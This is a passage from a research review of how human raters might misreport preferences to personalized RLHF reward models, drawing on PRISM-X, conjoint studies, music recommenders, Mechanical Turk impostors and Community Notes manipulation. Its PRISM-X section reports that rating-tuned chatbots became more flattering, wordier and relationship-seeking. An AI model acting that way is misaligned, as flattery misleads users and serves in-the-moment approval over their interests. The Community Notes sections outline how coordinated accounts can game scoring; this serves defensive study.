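*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* covers such raters in its theory. Its method, P-ShareLoRA, adjusts the reward model's parameters separately for each rater but builds all the adjustments from one shared matrix. The bound on how far rater *i*'s policy falls short of the best one includes the term

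$$b_i = \lVert \Delta\Theta_i^\star - \Theta_i^\diamond \rVert_F^2$$

where $\Delta\Theta_i^\star$ is the adjustment that would describe her perfectly and $\Theta_i^\diamond$ is her part of the best approximation that the shared matrix allows for everyone together. Two of the other terms shrink as raters give more comparisons, and a third depends on how badly the shared matrix fits raters on average. The term $b_i$ depends on how unusual she is, and more answers from her do not reduce it. It is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that she will be badly served, but it offers her little assurance that honest answers will eventually get her a good model.

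The experiments used 5,373 comparisons from each of the five workers who had judged the most Reddit summaries. With a reward model built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, P-ShareLoRA reached 74.65% accuracy, compared with 73.25% for the best existing method. With GPT-J, an older model, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. The best version of P-ShareLoRA was the most accurate method for most of the five workers, but not all.

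That version was first trained on all raters' answers together and only later gave each rater a separate part, so a false answer in the first phase would affect every rater's starting point. With only five raters, each supplies a fifth of the data that trains the shared matrix, whereas each rater in LoRe's PRISM test has about 0.16% of the weight. Accuracy gains in such a small group are therefore weak evidence about a large system.

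### Models tested by the people they were tuned to

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated chatbot responses for PRISM returned two years later to try models, some trained on their earlier ratings. Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which. One was the unmodified Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one received a written description of the participant, one had learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and one used a separate code for each participant.

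Participants preferred both models trained on ratings to the other two, but only slightly preferred the personalized model to the pooled one. LoRe's much larger gain on the same dataset was in predicting people's choices between old responses, a different task from holding a new conversation. Participants' tastes may also have changed in two years. Kirk and colleagues add that pooled training can also personalize somewhat, because people with different tastes tend to ask about different things.

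A small advantage for the personalized model gives raters less reason to be honest and also less reason to lie about their own tastes. If most of what a rater gets comes from parameters that everyone trains, her incentives are close to those in an ordinary pool. Kirk and colleagues' method also trains a generic code on all raters' answers and uses it for people who never rated anything. A rater with nosy preferences could therefore influence what strangers get, even though the system is nominally personalized.

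The tuned models also became more flattering, wordier, and more likely to try to form a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn of harm over time. A rater can answer honestly and still get a system she would later regret, because a per-rater model learns what she picks in the moment.

### The missing test of strategic raters

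None of these experiments includes raters who misreport. One search of the preprint server arXiv for papers from 2025 onward that simulate strategic raters under per-user or per-group reward models found none, but it may have missed some. In related work, Sun and colleagues' simulated groups submitted false reward functions, but no model learned those functions from false comparisons. The attacks on federated learning and on Licchavi's alternatives used false data, but they targeted the common weights of image classifiers.

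The P-ShareLoRA experiments include a version of Park and colleagues' method among the methods they compare. This version keeps the first 70% of the network's layers fixed as the shared representation and trains the other 30% separately for each worker. The workers' answers can't change the shared layers, so workers can't manipulate them as raters can when they train the representation jointly. The experiments don't test Park and colleagues' charge for strategic raters, which requires raters to state probabilities, whereas these workers picked one of two summaries.

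Recorded choices cannot reveal strategic raters, because the data do not include which answers were honest. A model that reproduced a lie would score well. Simulated users allow a proper test, since the researcher knows their true tastes. In LoRe's simulation, for example, a researcher could program 1%, 10% or 50% of the 1,000 users to misreport, retrain the shared functions, and measure accuracy against everyone's true preferences. Comparing the results for liars, honest raters and new users with those from an all-honest run would show which groups gained or lost accuracy.

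### The limits of simulated raters

The simulated raters in current experiments are unusually consistent. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses eight public reward models as raters, trains on seven and then adapts to the eighth. Each one always picks the response that it scores higher. LoRe's simulated users are equally consistent, and they compare the best of eight responses with the worst, where a real person's answers would vary least. A human rater would have to exaggerate to answer so consistently. These simulations therefore remove the noise that gives honest raters a motive to exaggerate when they judge only a few pairs.

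Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play each returning participant in a copy of their experiment. It reproduced the overall ranking of the four models, but it predicted individual judgments far less well than people's own consistency would allow. The simulated participants were also much more alike than the real ones. Since the motive to misreport comes largely from disagreement, a simulation with such raters would probably understate that motive.

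*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives language models examples of one person's past judgments and has them predict that person's other judgments. Across 64 combinations of models and prompts, accuracy averaged 48.0% for judgments of harmlessness and 51.0% for helpfulness, compared with 45.2% and 49.6% without the person's examples. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The paper calls its averages conservative because they include poorly chosen combinations.

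A researcher could still program simulated raters to search for the lie that benefits them most, much as An and Du describe for auctions. This would estimate how much a rater could gain if she knew the training method and the other raters' answers. Real raters usually know neither, so they might miss a lie that a computer would find, or distort their answers in a way that hurts them. Some may never think of lying, or may refuse to. GPT-4o already fails to reproduce the same people's ordinary judgments, so telling it to answer strategically would not settle how common each of these behaviors is.

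## Evidence from people: laboratory, marketplace and platform

Only studies of real people can show how often people distort their answers, and in which direction. Most of this evidence comes from outside AI, from market research, music recommendation, online labor markets and a social network. In each setting, people's answers or ratings affect what they or others get, so each resembles part of a personalized reward model.

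### Products chosen from people's own answers

Market researchers routinely fit something close to a per-rater reward model. In choice-based conjoint analysis, a participant repeatedly chooses between versions of a product that differ in features such as size or brand, and the researcher estimates how much weight she gives to each feature. In most studies the choices are hypothetical and don't affect what she receives. In an incentive-aligned study they do. For example, the researcher may give her the version that her answers favor.

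Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned Conjoint Analysis*, compared choices that had real consequences with hypothetical ones. With snacks, models fitted to choices with real consequences correctly predicted participants' top two choices 36% of the time, compared with 16% for models fitted to hypothetical choices. Ding and colleagues had expected a gap because they doubted that choices without consequences reveal what people really want. *Barter Markets for Conjoint Analysis* reports two further studies, with three kinds of product, that tested predictions both immediately and two weeks later. It also found that real consequences generally improve prediction substantially.

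A researcher can rarely make every version of a product that participants might favor. Ding (2007), in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, designed a mechanism that needs only one real version. Honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium under this mechanism, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. In a test with iPod packages, the mechanism predicted purchases substantially better than a standard study did.

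Economists often use a random price to get this kind of result from a single product. The researcher estimates from a participant's answers how much she would pay, then draws a price at random. She buys only if the price is below that estimate. Suppose a package is worth $200 to her. If her answers suggest $300 and the price is $250, she overpays by $50. If her answers suggest $100 and the price is $150, she misses a bargain worth $50. Her answers determine whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best when they reflect her true value.

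Participants in the hypothetical studies could not gain by lying, because their answers changed nothing. The improvement therefore probably comes from participants taking more care, not from liars becoming honest. This makes the improvement most relevant to paid annotators of AI responses, who also get nothing that depends on their tastes. They may report their preferences less accurately than they would if they were going to use the system.

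The experiments provide much less evidence about strategic raters. Participants did not share a result that they could pull toward their own tastes, and the researchers chose the list of features, so participants had no reason to influence what the model could represent. Better prediction also doesn't prove that the answers were strictly honest, since exaggerated answers are easier to predict too.

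### Listeners who know what their clicks will train

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* comes closer to comparing a personal model with a pooled one. The researchers recruited 750 people online and kept 657 after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each participant used a music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. Half read that an algorithm would learn their tastes and then recommend music for them to evaluate. The other half read that the researchers would learn what the general population likes.

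Before the second session, the researchers also told one group that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told another that it would pay more attention to listening time, and gave a third no information. The player actually chose every song at random from the same pool, so clicks did not affect later songs, and any difference between the groups came from what they believed.

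Participants who expected to receive their own recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who were helping to learn general tastes. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. Participants who read that the algorithm took likes and dislikes into account used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who read that it took listening time into account. The listening-time group used the buttons less than participants who received no information about the algorithm, even though the group's instructions never mentioned the buttons.

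The first result suggests that people put more work into feedback when it trains a model of their own. But the researchers did not know participants' real taste in music, so they could not tell whether a particular like was false. A participant who presses the like button more often may be reporting more of her real opinions.

If participants were distorting their behavior to get better recommendations, information about the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations. The researchers were surprised to find no strong evidence of this. They suggest that participants already believed, from using services like Spotify, that likes matter most. Some participants may also have just done what the instructions seemed to ask for. The researchers argue that this can't explain everything, because participants also changed behavior that the instructions didn't mention.

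People with more to gain responded more strongly. The promise of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among participants who used music recommendation services more than once a week, and 1.5 among the rest. The sample included only about 200 infrequent users, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. They used ChatGPT to classify the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% of participants as definitely strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% is a rough figure, since its standard deviation across sessions was 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behavior, which may have prompted some people to agree.

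One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid a feed full of similar ones. Several used private browsing or separate accounts to keep some of their activity out of their profiles.

All of these people were describing systems that already personalize, so personalization does not end the distortion. The punk fan's lie fits the theory of reward models that are too coarse, since the false like conveyed a true preference for a genre. That like would help a model that learns only about genres serve this person better, but it would lead a model that learns about individual songs to recommend one they hate. Because some people overstate their liking and others understate it, a developer could not fix the data with a single correction.

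Music is a low-stakes setting, and the researchers say it is unclear whether their findings extend to other settings. Raters of AI responses also have fewer ways to send a signal than listeners do, because they usually have to pick one of two answers that someone else selected. Still, the design could easily be adapted to them. A developer could give all raters the same pairs, telling half that their comparisons will train their own assistant and the other half that the comparisons will train one assistant for everybody. Letting raters later choose a response to keep and use would provide a more honest benchmark, as in the conjoint studies.

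### False group membership among paid workers

A per-group reward model depends on the developer knowing who belongs to the group. In *Lie for a Dime*, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) report four studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, in which a substantial number of workers tried to qualify by misstating characteristics such as their demographics or the products they owned. They warn that when researchers recruit from a rare population, impostors can supply a large proportion of the responses.

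Most participants in a study can be impostors even when most answers to its screening questions are honest, a point made in the paper's subtitle. Suppose that 1,000 workers see a task meant for a group that only 20 of them belong to, and that 5% of the others falsely claim membership. The developer then recruits 20 real members and 49 impostors, so 71% of the recruits are impostors. If half of the workers belonged to the group, less than 5% of the recruits would be impostors at the same rate of lying.

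This would matter a lot for a reward model meant to protect a minority. If the 20 real members want a bluntness of 0.8 and the 49 impostors want 0.2, averaging their answers sets the model's bluntness at about 0.37, and taking the median sets it at 0.2.

Measured rates of lying vary, partly because studies measure it differently. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* describes a University of Pennsylvania study in which between 10% and 23% of participants in a paid survey about flu vaccination misled the researchers about their eligibility. Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a Mechanical Turk task for people who had written more than ten Yelp reviews. Almost 900 workers started it, but all but 33 dropped out when the researcher asked for a screenshot as proof. Some who dropped out may have had the reviews and not wanted to bother with the screenshot, so the share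 of impostors was probably lower than the dropout rate.

Workers can lie to qualify only if they know or can guess what the researcher is looking for. A developer could therefore pay everyone to answer background questions first, then invite the groups it needs. This works less well if people can answer the questions again. Wessling and colleagues link the false answers that Chandler and Paolacci found to workers' ability to retake a screening survey or falsify their identity.

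The workers in these studies wanted paid work, and nobody trained a model on their answers. The studies therefore don't show whether raters would falsely claim to belong to a group to influence what its members get. They do show that a developer should expect false claims even from people with no stake in the model. Ensuring that each group's own model serves it best would not stop these claims, because the workers will never use the model.

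An impostor who qualifies also has to decide how to answer the comparisons. She can give her own opinions, in which case the group's model learns an outsider's tastes, or try to go unnoticed by guessing what the group would say, in which case it learns a stereotype.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes is a fact-checking program on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteer contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have launched similar programs. The Community Notes formula learns a separate number for each contributor and a shared score for each note, so it resembles a set of per-rater models that share one part.

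X records the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain, the core of the system predicts contributor *u*'s rating of note *n* as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, $i_u$ is how lenient the contributor is, $f_u$ is her viewpoint, $f_n$ is the note's slant and $i_n$ is its helpfulness. Training fits all of these numbers together to the recorded ratings, with small penalties for large values. The model has no built-in definition of viewpoint, but the fitted $f_u$ usually corresponds to political orientation.

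The product $f_u f_n$ has the same form as Park and colleagues' per-rater reward, with one shared dimension. A personalized system would use this term to show each person what she prefers, but X uses it to account for partisan support and then leaves it out when deciding whether to show a note. Under the basic rule, X shows the note publicly only if $i_n$ exceeds 0.40.

Suppose 1,000 contributors of average leniency rate a note, 900 with a viewpoint of 0.5 and 100 with a viewpoint of −0.5, and $\mu$ is 0.17. Everyone in the larger group finds the note helpful and no one in the smaller group does, so the average ratings after subtracting $\mu$ are 0.83 and −0.17. If we hold the contributors' leniency and viewpoint values fixed and ignore the penalties, fitting the note means drawing a straight line through those two points. The note's score is the line's height at a viewpoint of zero, which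 is 0.33, so X doesn't show the note even though 90% of the contributors found it helpful. A note that 70% of each group found helpful would score 0.53 and appear.

Adding more one-sided supporters doesn't raise the score, which would still be 0.33 with 9,000 of them. If nobody from the other side rates the note, the split of credit between helpfulness and slant depends on the penalty for each. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* gives these penalties as 0.15 for helpfulness and 0.03 for slant, so the model tends to attribute support to slant. With those values, unanimous support from contributors with a viewpoint of 0.5 can't raise the score above about 0.37, however many join in.

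In the first example the score is the average of the two sides' averages, so one rating from the smaller side counts nine times as much as one from the larger side. The ratio is the same in the earlier example of two equally weighted reward models, where a rater could gain influence by claiming to belong to the smaller group. Contributors to Community Notes don't declare a side. The model infers it from their past ratings, so lying about it means building up a misleading record.

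Contributors with no record also have an advantage. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the penalties pull a new contributor's viewpoint toward zero. She looks neutral until she has rated enough notes, and neutral contributors' ratings are among those that affect the score most.

The formula does not stop people from overstating an opinion, since a contributor who finds a note somewhat helpful can rate it helpful. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, only 3.1% of almost 127 million ratings were in the middle category. This is consistent with exaggeration, but it could also mean that most contributors do not find the middle option useful.

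### Accounts that only seem to disagree

Selvam and colleagues simulated how a coordinated group of accounts could build and exploit misleading rating records. The accounts first rate existing notes so that the model places the accounts at different viewpoints. They then all support the same note, and the model treats this as agreement between people with different viewpoints. The simulations used a copy of the public data from January 2025, and the researchers did not manipulate any notes on X.

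The researchers counted how many extra ratings each recent note would need to cross the threshold. Of the notes that scored below the median, between 7.0% and 10.7% needed fewer than ten, depending on how extreme the manipulating accounts' viewpoints could be. Among notes that contributors clearly disliked, fewer than ten ratings were enough for at most 1% of those in the bottom quarter and for none of those that X would label unhelpful. The researchers estimated that manipulating a single note would cost about $30 if no other safeguards applied, almost all of it for maintaining the accounts.

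They also proved that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose all of a note's supporters have similar viewpoints on one side, and a contributor further out on the same side rates the note "not helpful". The line through the ratings becomes steeper, so its height at zero rises. An honest critic can therefore help a note she dislikes, and a contributor who understands the formula can rate a note "not helpful" in order to raise its score.

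X's full system also looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of contributors, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. This last requirement does little against accounts that already pose as both sides, so the researchers developed another safeguard, which X has adopted. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X asked contributors to give, and blocks the note if the new score differs too much from the original. Attackers then can't simply choose which notes to influence. The researchers estimate that if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts.

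Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth was an intern there, so they had an interest in showing that the problem is under control. But they also had access to the system and published a weakness in it. The paper's percentages are for the core formula alone, with no other protections and no response from other contributors, so they don't show how often attempts succeed on X.

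Reward model developers normally decide which pairs each rater sees, so they have much the same protection from the start. Unlike X, they also rarely publish their raters' answers, so a rater would find it harder to work out what the model has learned about her. But a system that lets volunteers choose what to rate and gives extra weight to agreement between different kinds of rater would have the same weakness as Community Notes.

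### Contributors who bury helpful notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied the opposite aim, keeping helpful notes from appearing. They ran X's published code on about 1.8 million simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 contributors. Because they had created the notes, they knew which were truly helpful. Some contributors deliberately gave helpful notes low ratings.

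In one version, the dishonest contributors targeted only helpful notes with a particular slant, as people might do to protect their own side's posts. When they made up about 20% of contributors, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted and treated the other notes much as before. If contributors were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. In another version, the dishonest contributors targeted helpful notes of every kind, which is closer to sabotage than to misreporting for one's own benefit. About 12% of contributors could then suppress every helpful note if they did this consistently.

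X's code filters out contributors as unreliable if their ratings match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. The filter worked well against small numbers of dishonest contributors. Once there were enough of them to change the final decisions, their ratings began to match those decisions, and the filter no longer removed them. A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with a consensus would face the same problem, because dishonest raters also help form the consensus.

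Even when everyone was honest, the algorithm failed to show roughly 30% to 40% of helpful notes in the baseline simulation. When Truong and colleagues had each of 2,000 contributors rate all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%. Sparse data seem to account for much of the difference, and most reward models also have to work with sparse data.

Unlike real liars, who would sometimes misjudge, the simulated liars knew exactly how helpful each note was. However, they made no effort to disguise their viewpoints. Real data can't easily show whether such campaigns take place. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes that contributors rated helpful enough to publish has broadly declined since May 2024. Coordinated low ratings could cause this decline, but so could worse notes or too few ratings.

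### What happens when agreement earns influence

The evidence about real contributors comes from a rule change in September 2022, when X began to give each contributor a score that rises when her ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses X's public data to compare behavior before and after the change.

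The share of contributors on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained there moved closer to the center on average, although the ranges around the two averages overlap considerably. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the match between a person's viewpoint and a note's slant had predicted her ratings well, but the rank correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority contributors' ratings that went to notes on controversial topics also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other contributors.

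This pattern suggests that people in the minority began rating notes the way they expected the majority to, hiding their disagreement rather than exaggerating, as Carla does. Park and colleagues' charge would push indifferent paid annotators the same way.

Alimohammadi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between controversial and other topics are descriptive and don't identify the cause. X did not assign the new rule at random, and it relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. The data are therefore consistent with contributors conforming, but do not prove it. If contributors were conforming, a developer who pays or keeps annotators according to how often they agree with one another would collect data that understate their disagreement. Personalized reward models fitted to such data would differ less than the raters do.

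Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to contributors whose ratings the model can predict from their viewpoint, whether or not they agree with the majority. This weighting reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. Goyal and colleagues object to treating consistency as a sign of reliability. A partisan who always supports her own side is very predictable, but her ratings provide no information about a note's quality.

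Once the standard formula has accounted for viewpoint, it gives everyone's ratings equal influence on a note's helpfulness score. Goyal and colleagues instead give more influence to contributors whose ratings, after accounting for viewpoint, more closely follow the helpfulness scores learned from everyone. They measure this with one added number per contributor. In tests on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard formula's accuracy on widely rated notes. Simulated attackers added to the real data also moved their targets' scores much less than under the standard formula.

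These weights give a strategic contributor new ways to gain influence, by being predictable under the first and by agreeing with the shared scores under the second. Goyal and colleagues claim a built-in defense only against naive attacks. A patient contributor could rate honestly on notes she doesn't care about, earn a high weight, and then use it on the few notes she does care about. A developer who weights raters by their past reliability would give them the same opportunity.
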